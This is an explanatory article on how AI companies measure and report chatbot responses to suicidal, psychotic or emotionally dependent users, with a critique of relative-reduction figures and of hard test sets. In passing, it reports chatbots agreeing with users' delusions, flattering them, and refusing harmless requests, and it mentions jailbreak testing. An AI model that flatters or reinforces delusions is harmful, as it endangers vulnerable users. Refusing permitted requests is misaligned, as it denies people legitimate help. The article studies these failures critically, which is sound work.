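# Verifying AI companies' claims about harmful mental-health responses

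## What the companies have claimed

Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of them are suicidal, psychotic or manic, and some have grown so attached to the chatbot that they neglect the rest of their lives. A few chatbot companies now publish figures on how well their products respond in such cases. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) that an update to ChatGPT had reduced "responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%".

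The figure is the change in how often ChatGPT's replies broke OpenAI's own rules, as counted by OpenAI in conversations it selected. A newspaper reader would probably take it to mean that about two thirds of the harm, or more, has gone. That may be true, but the figure doesn't measure harm directly.

The update went live on 3 October 2025 and dealt with three categories of conversation. The first combines psychosis and mania. A person with psychosis loses touch with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations, while a person with mania is abnormally elated or driven, sleeps little and takes risks. The second category is suicide and self-harm. The third is emotional reliance, which means signs of an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, obligations or the user's own well-being. OpenAI did not make depression a separate category because its work on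 suicide already covered the most acute cases.

For each area, the company keeps a taxonomy, a written guide to the types of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired replies in each. In one published example, a user says they like talking to an AI more than to real people. The desired reply is friendly but points out what people can offer that a chatbot can't. In another, a user believes that aircraft overhead are stealing their thoughts. The desired reply takes the fear seriously, says that no aircraft can do this, suggests a calming exercise and mentions a crisis line.

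OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it does "not fully comply" with the rules in its taxonomies. The total can therefore include both small lapses and dangerous answers, and the company published no breakdown by severity. OpenAI also uses the same taxonomies to train the model and to score it. That is a sensible way to build a product, but a good score then shows only that the model has learned the rules, not whether they are the right ones.

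OpenAI also published estimates of prevalence, meaning the share of all users, messages or conversations in which something occurs. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The corresponding shares of messages were 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03%, though the suicide estimate for messages also includes implicit signs, and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users belong to more than one group, so the shares can't be added to get a total. OpenAI warned that all the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

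ABC7 News reported the 0.15% figure under the headline *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares from October 2025 still hold, about 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 700,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI estimated how many people show these signs, but not how many received a bad reply.

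### How a rate is made

To produce a figure of this kind, someone chooses a set of conversations, obtains the chatbot's replies, grades each reply as acceptable or not, and counts the failures. If 50 of 200 replies fail, the rate of undesired responses is 25%. If a newer model fails on 10 of the same 200 conversations, its rate is 5%. The absolute reduction is then 20 percentage points (25% minus 5%), and the relative reduction, the fall as a share of the starting rate, is 80% (20 divided by 25).

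Each step involves choices that affect the result. The company can use real conversations between users and the chatbot to produce an estimate, called an online measurement. These conversations show what is happening in the product, but the relevant ones are rare and hard to find. The company can instead run an offline evaluation, a test on prepared or simulated conversations, usually before release. This test can concentrate on hard cases, but its conversations then no longer resemble ordinary use.

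Unlike a review of live traffic, a test requires someone to generate the replies. The tester can give the model an unfinished conversation and ask for the next reply, or have it hold a long conversation with a simulated user, a language model or script that plays a person in distress. The tester also decides which parts of the product to include, since the model may behave differently without the company's standing instructions and a helpline banner.

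A clinician or an automated grader then gives the reply a response grade, which is a verdict on whether it was acceptable. An automated grader, also called a judge, is a language model that checks another model's replies against a rubric. The failure rate also depends on whether replies or conversations are counted. In a single conversation of fifty replies, one bad reply gives a failure rate of 2% if replies are counted and 100% if conversations are counted.

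### Three comparisons behind one range

OpenAI supported its October claim with live traffic, automated tests and clinicians' ratings. The clinicians' ratings have a different starting point from the rest.

| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Live traffic: fall in undesired responses | Automated test: share of replies that comply | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
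| *Models compared* | – | GPT-5 of August with GPT-5 of October | GPT-5 of August with GPT-5 of October | GPT-4o with GPT-5 of October |
| Psychosis, mania and related signs | 0.07% | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% (n=677) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% (n=630) |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% (n=507) |

The headline range of 65-80% matches the live-traffic column. GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and the baseline is its 15 August version. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to the new model together with "additional safeguards". The company had also begun to reroute sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the fall came from the new model. OpenAI did not publish the rates from which it calculated the falls.

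The automated tests used more than 1,000 conversations in each area. OpenAI chose them for their difficulty and cautions that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety-testing document released with the model, gives the scores in more detail. Language models graded the replies, and the score, called not_unsafe, is the share that do not violate OpenAI's policy. It rose from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance.

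The post's figures of 27% to 92% and 50% to 97% look like the addendum's results with the decimals cut off. But the post describes them as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behavior", while the addendum describes them as the share without disallowed content. Avoiding disallowed content is an easier standard to meet than giving a good reply, and a curt, useless answer might meet it. The two documents don't make clear which standard the graders applied.

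The suicide figures are harder to reconcile. The addendum has two scores, one for conversations about self-harm intent (0.874 in August, 0.933 in October) and one for requests for instructions (0.805 and 0.890). The post has 77% for August and 91% for October. Both August scores in the addendum are above 80%, so no average of them could be 77%. OpenAI must have used different conversations or a different scoring method for the post, but it doesn't say which.

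Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the October GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model. The three values of n sum to 1,814, in line with the "more than 1,800" responses that OpenAI says they reviewed, so n seems to count replies, possibly those of both models together. The clinicians found falls of 39% to 52%, well short of the headline range. It is unclear whether they saw a smaller improvement than OpenAI's automated systems did, because the automated comparison was with the August GPT-5. OpenAI published neither clinicians' ratings of that version nor automated scores for GPT-4o, either of which would have linked the two baselines. The clinicians also disagreed with one another on a fair share of replies. ABC7 News reported the 52% as the latest update's effect on responses about suicide and self-harm, although that update replaced the August GPT-5, not GPT-4o.

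OpenAI also reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in long conversations, where safeguards had tended to weaken. The figure came from a new set of hard cases drawn from real scenarios, and OpenAI did not define reliability.

These claims apply to one version of one model, and a claimed reduction may not last long. Sixteen days after the October post, OpenAI released a successor. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives it slightly lower offline scores on mental health and emotional reliance than the October model, though still better than the August one. Early live measurements of the Instant model pointed to a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing worse results so soon after reporting an improvement.

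### Anthropic's rates and OpenAI's later claims

In December 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published its own figures in *Protecting the wellbeing of our users*. Most are plain rates, which are easier to read than the reductions OpenAI reported. On single messages that carried a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 98.6% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. The refusal rate matters because a model that refused everything could score perfectly on the risky messages.

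The models did less well in longer conversations, where testers checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and disclosing too much. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

A harder test used real conversations that users had shared with Anthropic through a feedback button. The testers gave each model a conversation that an older Claude had handled, sometimes badly, and had it continue as though the earlier replies were its own. Opus 4.5 recovered 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic notes that this measures whether a model can recover when a conversation has gone badly, not how likely it is to let one go badly.

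For sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, Anthropic went back to giving only relative figures. Its 4.5 models scored 70-85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions. In that test, one Claude model played out the scenario, another graded the transcript, and people spot-checked the grades. But when the testers had the new models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, and the small Haiku 4.5 did best at 37%. Anthropic attributes this to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Opus 4.5 to push back less because users could find too much pushback excessive. The post thus gives Opus 4.5 scores of 98.6%, 91%, 86% and 10%, and a less forthcoming company could have published only the first.

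Anthropic ran these evaluations without its system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on the company's website. The website also has a separate program that checks for signs of crisis and displays a banner with helplines. The figures therefore describe the model alone, and people who use the full product may fare better. OpenAI's figures come from live traffic, so they describe the full product. This difference is enough to rule out ranking the two companies on these numbers, and they may also define an acceptable reply differently.

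OpenAI made its next large claim on 14 May 2026, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It concerned danger that becomes visible only gradually, when a request that looks harmless follows earlier signs of distress. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to take more account of such signs, and used a separate model to write "safety summaries", short notes on warning signs that ChatGPT could use in a later conversation. In internal tests on hard cases, "safe-response performance" within one long conversation improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, on the then default model GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively.

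OpenAI gave neither a starting rate nor a final one for any of these. A 50% improvement could mean, for example, that safe replies rose from 60% to 90%, or from 40% to 90% if the company meant percentage points. On a looser reading, it could mean that failures halved, with safe replies rising from 80% to 90%. The October claim was about undesired responses becoming rarer, and the May claim is about safe ones becoming more common, so readers can't compare the two to identify a trend.

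OpenAI reported that its safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. It did not disclose who or what assigned the scores.

Such scores have since become routine. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate long mental-health conversations, but it gave no rates. In September, the company released MentalHealthBench, an open set of test conversations that it developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The set is not limited to emergencies. By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for two newer models, had separate sections for both kinds of test.

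### Google, Meta and Character.AI

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in publishing figures at all. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compared what six AI developers had made public by February 2026. It found policies on suicide and self-harm at every company except the Chinese firm DeepSeek. The companies were much less consistent in clearly documenting how they detect conversations about suicide and self-harm, respond to them, and judge success.

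Google's main recent statement, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), describes a one-touch link to crisis lines that stays visible for the rest of a conversation with Gemini, training that teaches the model not to reinforce false beliefs, and $30 million for helplines over three years. It gives no rate of good or bad replies, before or after these changes.

Meta came closer, completing three of the four steps but publishing no count. For the July 2026 changes described in its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), more than 75 clinicians who specialize in teenagers' mental health reviewed its chatbot's replies to hundreds of prompts and judged whether they were appropriate. The one large number Meta gave, over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year, comes from its existing work on Facebook and Instagram posts and doesn't measure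 how the chatbot replies.

Meta has also tested its competitors' chatbots. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that in a single round in August 2025, Meta sent them more than 45,000 prompts, many in the voice of a child in crisis. Meta called this standard safety testing. The documents WIRED saw don't show what happened to the results, which might have allowed the kind of comparison between companies that the public lacks.

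In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, citing questions from regulators among its reasons (Fortune, 2025). The ban removes under-18s from the risk to the extent that the age checks work, but it involves no measurement of how the chatbot had been answering them.

Some figures on Character.AI are available because Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, demanded them. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists 642 confirmed user reports related to self-harm on Character.AI worldwide between July and September 2025. Its smaller competitors Chai and Nomi had 28 and 2. These counts are not adjusted for the number of users, and they also depend on how readily users complain. Nomi, which had the fewest reports, had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation and, unlike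 Character.AI, did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts.

### What to ask of a figure

The next such claim will probably be a single percentage. Readers can first ask whether it is a percentage of replies, conversations or users, and what rule defines a failure. They can then ask how those were chosen, because the same model can get nearly perfect results on single messages with an obvious risk and mediocre results on long conversations selected because earlier models failed on them.

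Saltz and Leibowicz prepared their primer for a March 2026 workshop that OpenAI hosted and several AI companies attended. Participants broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. The obvious alternative is a third-party audit, an evaluation by a body that the company neither owns nor directs, with the terms of that body's access disclosed.

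A company that claims a reduction also needs to state which earlier version it compared against, which conversations it used, and what the starting rate was. It also matters when the company chose that comparison. In clinical trials, researchers are expected to fix the outcome, sample and analysis publicly before they know the results, a practice called registration. None of the companies mentions having done this.

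OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures all measure text rather than patient outcomes, such as suicide attempts, hospital admissions or recoveries. In medicine, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters to the patient is called a surrogate outcome, and there is a long history of surrogates improving while patients did not.

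## Relative and absolute reductions

The 65-80% in OpenAI's October headline is a relative reduction from an undisclosed starting rate. Medical researchers have argued for decades about relative reductions, mostly for drugs, and the same arithmetic applies to chatbot replies.

The failure rate is *p*₀ before a change and *p*₁ after it. The example in the table comes from *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), a review by Cochrane, an international network that summarizes medical research. Over three years, 10% of people who didn't take an osteoporosis drug broke a hip, compared with 5% of people who did.

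| Measure | Formula | Osteoporosis drug |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / *p*₀ | 50% |
| Absolute reduction | *p*₀ − *p*₁ | 5 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) | 20 |

The number needed to treat is how many people have to take the drug for one more of them to avoid a fracture. The chatbot equivalent is how many replies the new model has to give, on average, to avoid one failure that the old model would have produced.

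The absolute reduction is the relative reduction multiplied by the starting rate, so a reader who has only the relative figure can't work out the other two. If 0.2% of untreated people broke a hip, a treatment that cut the risk by 50% would spare one person in 1,000.

### What trial authors have to report

Under item 26 of CONSORT 2025, the reporting standard for randomized trials, trial authors should report the number of participants analysed in each group, the result in each group, and the size of the effect with its precision for each main outcome. Precision is usually given as a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. If the outcome either happens or doesn't, such as a grader accepting a reply, they should report both the absolute and the relative effect.

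The commentary on the standard, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, reproduces results from a trial in newborn babies as a model of good reporting. Of 1,344 babies in the early-treatment group, 31.9% died or still depended on oxygen at their expected date of delivery, compared with 38.2% of 1,346 in the group with delayed, selective treatment. That is a relative reduction of 16% (interval 7% to 25%) and an absolute reduction of 6.3 percentage points (2.7 to 9.9). These results fit on one line, and readers can calculate from the absolute reduction that doctors have to treat about 16 babies early for one more to avoid both outcomes.

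Only 8-20% of published medical trials follow the rule, according to reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*. One review of trial reports, *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, suggests that the rates in each group plus either measure of effect could be enough. OpenAI's live-traffic figures don't meet even this looser standard, because they include no rates.

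### How people read a relative figure

The CONSORT rule exists partly because readers tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, tested this on 2,978 volunteers, who imagined that a doctor had offered them statins for high cholesterol. Each volunteer saw one of six descriptions of the same benefit, a 30% cut in a 6% ten-year risk of heart disease, or 1.8 percentage points. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the pills, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw absolute figures. The gap was about 20 points both among people who worried most about heart disease and among people who gave equal weight to the cost and bother of the pills.

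A Cochrane review of 35 studies also found that people judged a benefit to be larger when they saw it in relative rather than absolute terms. The relative format was more persuasive by about two thirds of a standard deviation, and health professionals were as susceptible as consumers. None of the studies measured what people later did, so the evidence covers only judgments and stated choices.

Doctors can greatly overestimate a treatment's benefit. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, asked 542 American clinicians about a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The median clinician put the patient's risk of a stroke at 5% and the chance that warfarin, a blood thinner, would prevent one within a year at 50%. About 70% of the clinicians gave a benefit larger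 than the risk, which is impossible because a drug can't prevent more strokes than would have happened without it. The true absolute reduction was between 0.2 and 1 percentage point. The paper also cites the head of the US Food and Drug Administration, who said during the COVID-19 pandemic that plasma therapy would have saved 35 out of 100 patients. The 35% was a relative reduction, and the absolute reduction was 3 percentage points.

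Absolute numbers had mixed results in *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding* (Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024). The trial gave 101 Brazilian dentists a scenario in which 4 in 100 patients with gum disease lose several teeth if untreated. Treatment prevents this for one of the four, or for two if it includes antibiotics. Among dentists who saw the 4% baseline with relative reductions of 25% and 50%, 69% greatly overestimated the benefit, and the most common answers were that 25 and 50 patients in 100 would benefit. Of those who saw absolute numbers, 45% also greatly overestimated it, often because they counted every patient who kept their teeth as a treatment success. The format made no clear difference to whether dentists would recommend the antibiotics.

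Presenting a reduction in several ways at once may work best. *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (I.M. Matters, 2011) reported on a survey experiment in Geneva in which doctors and former hospital patients judged a new drug that lowered deaths from 6% to 4%. Some saw these rates, some saw survival rise from 94% to 96%, some saw "reduction by a third", and some saw all three. Those who saw all three made the most accurate decisions.

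### The October update, recalculated

Of the results in OpenAI's October announcement, outsiders can do the whole calculation only for the automated tests, because OpenAI published both scores for them. Subtracting each not_unsafe score from 1 gives the failure rate.

| Test set | Failures, August | Failures, October | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Replies per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
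| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | 65.3 points | 90% | 1.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 46.9 points | 95% | 2.1 |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 5.9 points | 47% | 17 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.5 points | 44% | 12 |

The similarity between the 65.3-point reduction for mental health and the 65% reduction that OpenAI reported for live traffic seems to be a coincidence. The first is an absolute reduction on a set of hard cases, and the second is a relative reduction in real conversations. The relative reductions are 90% on the test, 65% in live traffic, and 39% in the clinicians' ratings, though the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. OpenAI could also have correctly reported the test result as a 239% increase in safe replies.

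For suicide and self-harm, the reported reduction is larger in live traffic (65%) than in the two tests in the table (47% and 44%), but OpenAI's other new safeguards were also operating in live traffic.

The October figures have no confidence intervals, which might matter for the clinicians' ratings. If the 677 mental-health replies were independent and split evenly between the two models, and GPT-4o failed on 40% of its replies, the 95% interval around the 39% fall would run from about 23% to 51%. Under the same assumptions, a 10% failure rate would give an interval from a 64% fall to a 3% rise, which is compatible with no improvement. The higher failure rate is more plausible because OpenAI describes the conversations as challenging, but readers have to guess the actual rate.

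### From a rate to a number of people

For live traffic, the missing starting rate matters more. If 20% of replies in the relevant conversations were undesired before the update, a 65% cut lowered the rate to 7%, a drop of 13 percentage points. If the starting rate was 2%, the same cut lowered it to 0.7%, a drop of 1.3 points. The new model avoids one failure in about every 8 replies in the first case and one in about every 77 in the second.

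Converting these rates into numbers of people requires a user count and some strong assumptions. WeRSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million in October 2025. Applying OpenAI's prevalence estimates to 800 million users gives 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The table assumes that these estimates are right, that everyone they include has the kind of conversation in which OpenAI measured the reduction, and that each person gets one reply that matters per week.

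| Group | Starting rate | Bad replies a week, before | After a 65% cut | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 20% | 112,000 | 39,200 | 72,800 |
| Psychosis or mania | 2% | 11,200 | 3,920 | 7,280 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 20% | 240,000 | 84,000 | 156,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 2% | 24,000 | 8,400 | 15,600 |

Both starting rates are invented, and the true rate may not lie between them. Still, the same headline could be true whether 84,000 or 8,400 people a week got a bad reply after the update.

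The assumption of one reply per person is the weakest. People in distress often write many messages. Suppose each person gets ten relevant replies and each reply fails independently. With a starting rate of 20% per reply, 89% of people would get at least one bad reply before the update and 52% after it. The update would cut bad replies by 65% but the number of people who get one by only 42%. With a starting rate of 2%, the share of people would fall from 18% to 7%, a cut of 63%, which is close to the headline figure. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would change these numbers.

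The number of bad replies also depends on how many people use ChatGPT. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, 50% more than in October 2025, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. If prevalence and the October model's failure rate had stayed the same, the number of bad replies would now be 48% lower than before the update, not 65%.

### What "improved by 50%" can mean

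OpenAI's May 2026 claim that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%" has at least three possible readings.

| Reading | Safe replies | Failures | Relative reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many again, from a low start | 40% → 60% | 60% → 40% | 33% |
| Half as many again, from a high start | 66% → 99% | 34% → 1% | 97% |
| 50 percentage points more | 40% → 90% | 60% → 10% | 83% |

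So the update may have removed a third of the failures or nearly all of them. But the claim does imply a minimum failure rate before the update. The share of safe replies can't exceed 100%, so if it rose by half, it started at two thirds or lower, and ChatGPT failed on at least a third of these test conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, ChatGPT failed on at least half. These were deliberately hard cases, and the failure rate in ordinary use was presumably much lower.

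Counting successes instead of failures makes an improvement look small when failures are already rare. If the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.7%, failures drop by 65%, but the share of good replies rises by only 1.3%, from 98% to 99.3%. A company that can choose between the two measures after seeing its results can nearly always report an impressive number.

Anthropic states that its sycophancy charts show relative performance, not absolute rates. It measured the 70-85% reduction against Opus 4.1, which it had already considered to have very low rates of sycophancy. If Opus 4.1 had been sycophantic in 2% of the scenarios, for example, the newer models would be sycophantic in 0.3% to 0.6% of them, a drop of less than two percentage points.

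Anthropic published its models' failure rates for suicide and self-harm. On single messages with a clear risk, the rate fell from 2.8% with Opus 4.1 to 1.4% with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic could have reported only as a 50% reduction. In longer conversations, the rate fell from 44% to 14%, a relative reduction of 68%. The relative reductions are fairly close, but the absolute reductions are 1.4 and 30 percentage points.

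Absolute rates also let readers compare benefits with drawbacks, which is Cochrane's main argument against giving relative figures alone. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero with Opus 4.1 to 0.075% with Opus 4.5, so the relative increase is undefined. In absolute terms, Opus 4.5 gave 14 fewer bad replies per 1,000 risky messages and less than one extra refusal per 1,000 harmless ones, a trade most people would accept.

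### The case for relative figures

A relative reduction can still be more useful for applying a result elsewhere. The absolute reduction depends on the starting risk, which differs between populations, while *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* notes that relative effects are on average more consistent. A doctor can apply the relative reduction from a trial to a patient's starting risk to get an absolute reduction for that patient. A chatbot company might likewise hope that a 65% cut holds across countries and age groups whose starting rates differ. OpenAI's own results are not encouraging, because the relative reduction on mental health for the same two versions of GPT-5 was 90% on the test set and 65% in live traffic, though the two measurements may also have used different standards.

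The other argument is that nobody knows the live starting rate well, because the relevant conversations are rare and hard to detect. A relative figure can still be accurate despite some of this uncertainty. If the company's system catches only half of the bad replies both before and after the update, a fall from 2% to 0.7% will look like a fall from 1% to 0.35%, which is still 65%. False alarms don't cancel out. If the system also wrongly flags another 1% of replies before and after the update, the same fall from 2% to 0.7% will look like one from 3% to 1.7%, or 43%. Without the rates, outsiders can't check how much error the relative figure might contain.

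A company that is uncertain about the starting rate should still publish it, with an interval. OpenAI almost certainly had estimates of the rates before and after the update, since it calculated a fall from them. It published its prevalence estimates despite their uncertainty and could have done the same with these rates, though a company may not like the headlines that would follow. If OpenAI had put the starting rate for conversations about suicide at between 1% and 4%, readers could have worked out, on the assumptions used above, that 12,000 to 48,000 people a week had been getting a bad reply and that the update reduced this to between 4,200 and 16,800. Even these wide ranges would have ruled out both a few hundred people and a few hundred thousand.

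## Company test sets and how their cases are chosen

OpenAI built the offline tests behind its October claim from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. This raises the failure rates and can exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next.

### The Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's main offline test is a collection of hard conversations called the Production Benchmarks, which covers about a dozen kinds of content, from harassment to self-harm. The company created it because its models had come close to full marks on an older test, so scores on that test no longer separated good models from better ones. With the October update, OpenAI added one set for emotional reliance and another for psychosis, mania and delusions. It built both "around cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses".

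When it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI said its test cases are typically very long conversations in which past models have already replied badly. For example, a user might have spent an hour describing coded messages from the neighbours while an older model agreed that the messages were real. The tester gives the new model the whole transcript, as though it had written those replies, and grades only what it writes next. To pass, the model has to contradict the earlier replies. OpenAI describes such cases as closer to a "worst case" than to typical use, so their error rates can't be applied to average traffic.

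A model can fail far more often on a company's test cases than in real conversations. On the harassment cases in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 broke the company's policy 17.8% of the time. OpenAI also replayed a broad sample of real conversations with the same model and estimated that about 0.056% of its replies might break that policy. The test-case rate is more than 300 times the estimated rate, mainly because harassment doesn't come up in most real conversations.

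Outsiders know little about the cases. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 document has "vanishingly little detail" on what the benchmarks test beyond the category names. Neither that document nor the October one gives the number of conversations in each set, identifies their languages, or explains how OpenAI chose among the candidates.

### Keeping only the failures

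Suppose a chatbot fails at random on 10% of conversations. Its maker runs 1,000 conversations and uses the 100 that failed as a test set. When the maker runs the chatbot on that set, it fails on only about 10 of the 100, because the failures are random. The failure rate has dropped from 100% to 10%, a relative reduction of 90%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also occurs in medicine, where patients who join a drug trial because of one very high blood pressure reading tend to have a lower reading next time, whether or not the drug works.

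OpenAI seems to have avoided the crudest version of this error. It ran the August model on the new sets "retrospectively", which suggests that it generated fresh replies instead of reusing the ones that got the conversations selected. A model whose failures were random and rare would then have passed most of the cases. The August model failed 73% of the mental-health cases, so its failures on them must have been fairly consistent, and regression to the mean can't explain most of the fall to 7%. If OpenAI did reuse some of the old replies, the 73% figure is too high.

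Even with fresh replies, a second bias favors the new model, because a test set that a company builds on its old model's weaknesses contains few of the new model's own. For example, suppose models A and B each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 conversations every time they are run, with only 10 failures in common. The models are equally good, but on a test set made from A's 100 failures, A fails all 100 and B fails 10, so B looks 90% better. A would look 90% better on a set made from B's failures.

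The October scores fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. From the August model to the October one, score changes on the 11 sets that OpenAI already had ranged from a loss of 0.8 percentage points to a gain of 12.5. Scores on the two sets it created for the update rose by 47 and 65 points. Larger gains on those two sets were to be expected, because OpenAI had aimed the update at the areas they cover. But it had also aimed the update at suicide and self-harm, where scores on the two existing sets rose by only 6 and 8.5 points.

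OpenAI has acknowledged the same effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that two older models refused fewer of the harmful requests than the new one. The company wrote that "this is expected" because it had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

A fairer comparison would use cases chosen without looking at either model's replies, or would add a second set made from the new model's failures and test both models on both sets. OpenAI could have built the second set a few weeks after the October update, when it had plenty of real conversations with the new model.

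The bad replies already in the transcripts complicate the comparison further. A new model that would never have agreed about the coded messages is still graded on how well it recovers from a conversation in which the assistant already has. This is realistic for people who return to an old conversation after an update. For everyone else, it matters more whether the new model would have let the conversation go wrong, which can't be tested with a fixed transcript.

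### What a hard test can and can't show

Hard test sets are closely related to red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model fail. If a red-teamer gets 12 dangerous replies in 300 attempts, the developer learns that the failure exists and has 12 examples to study. But the 4% rate reflects the red-teamer's skill and patience as much as the model, and a better red-teamer might have got 60 dangerous replies in the same number of attempts.

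Red-teaming can also show which of two models resists attacks better, if both face the same attacks and those attacks were not developed against only one of them. An attacker that adapts to each model is fairer than a fixed list of prompts. OpenAI used both adaptive attackers and fixed prompts in its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, and reported how the model's success rate changed with the number of attempts allowed to the adaptive attackers. This is a good way to report the results because readers can see how much effort went into breaking the model.

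Neither kind of test shows how common a failure is in ordinary use, and a better score may not mean that failures have become rarer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared scores on the challenging prompts in OpenAI's system cards with rates of misbehavior in real ChatGPT traffic after release. In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The scores on the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, about as often as guessing would.

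As an alternative, the researchers took a random sample of recent real conversations, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. This method got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. Thirteen cases are too few to establish that the hard prompts are worthless. The study also tested only OpenAI's Thinking models, which reason at length before answering, for many kinds of misbehavior, whereas the October claim concerned only mental health and the faster default model. But the October test scores are the same kind of evidence as the hard prompts in the study, so a company that uses such scores to claim its product has become safer has to address this result.

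### Getting back to ordinary traffic

Replaying a random sample of conversations can miss harmful mental-health responses if they are rare. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT replied badly to 2% of those, bad replies would make up 1 in 500,000 of all messages, which is below the limit. At a 20% failure rate, they would make up 1 in 50,000, and the method could probably detect them.

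In stratified sampling, survey researchers divide the population into groups called strata, sample the rare but important groups more heavily, and then weight each group's result by its true share of the population. A chatbot company could do the same with sensitive conversations.

| Type of conversation | Share of test set | Share of sensitive traffic | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
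| Single message with clear signs | 10% | 80% | 2% | 1% |
| Signs that emerge gradually | 30% | 18% | 10% | 6% |
| Long, with earlier bad replies | 60% | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| **Average over the test set** | | | 39.2% | 7.9% |
| **Weighted to traffic** | | | 4.6% | 2.1% |

The relative reduction is 80% on the test set and 55% in real traffic. Both figures are correct and come from the same replies. The new model improved most on the hardest conversations, which dominate the test but are rare in practice. A different mix of cases could therefore explain some of the gap between OpenAI's 90% on its mental-health test and its 65% in live traffic.

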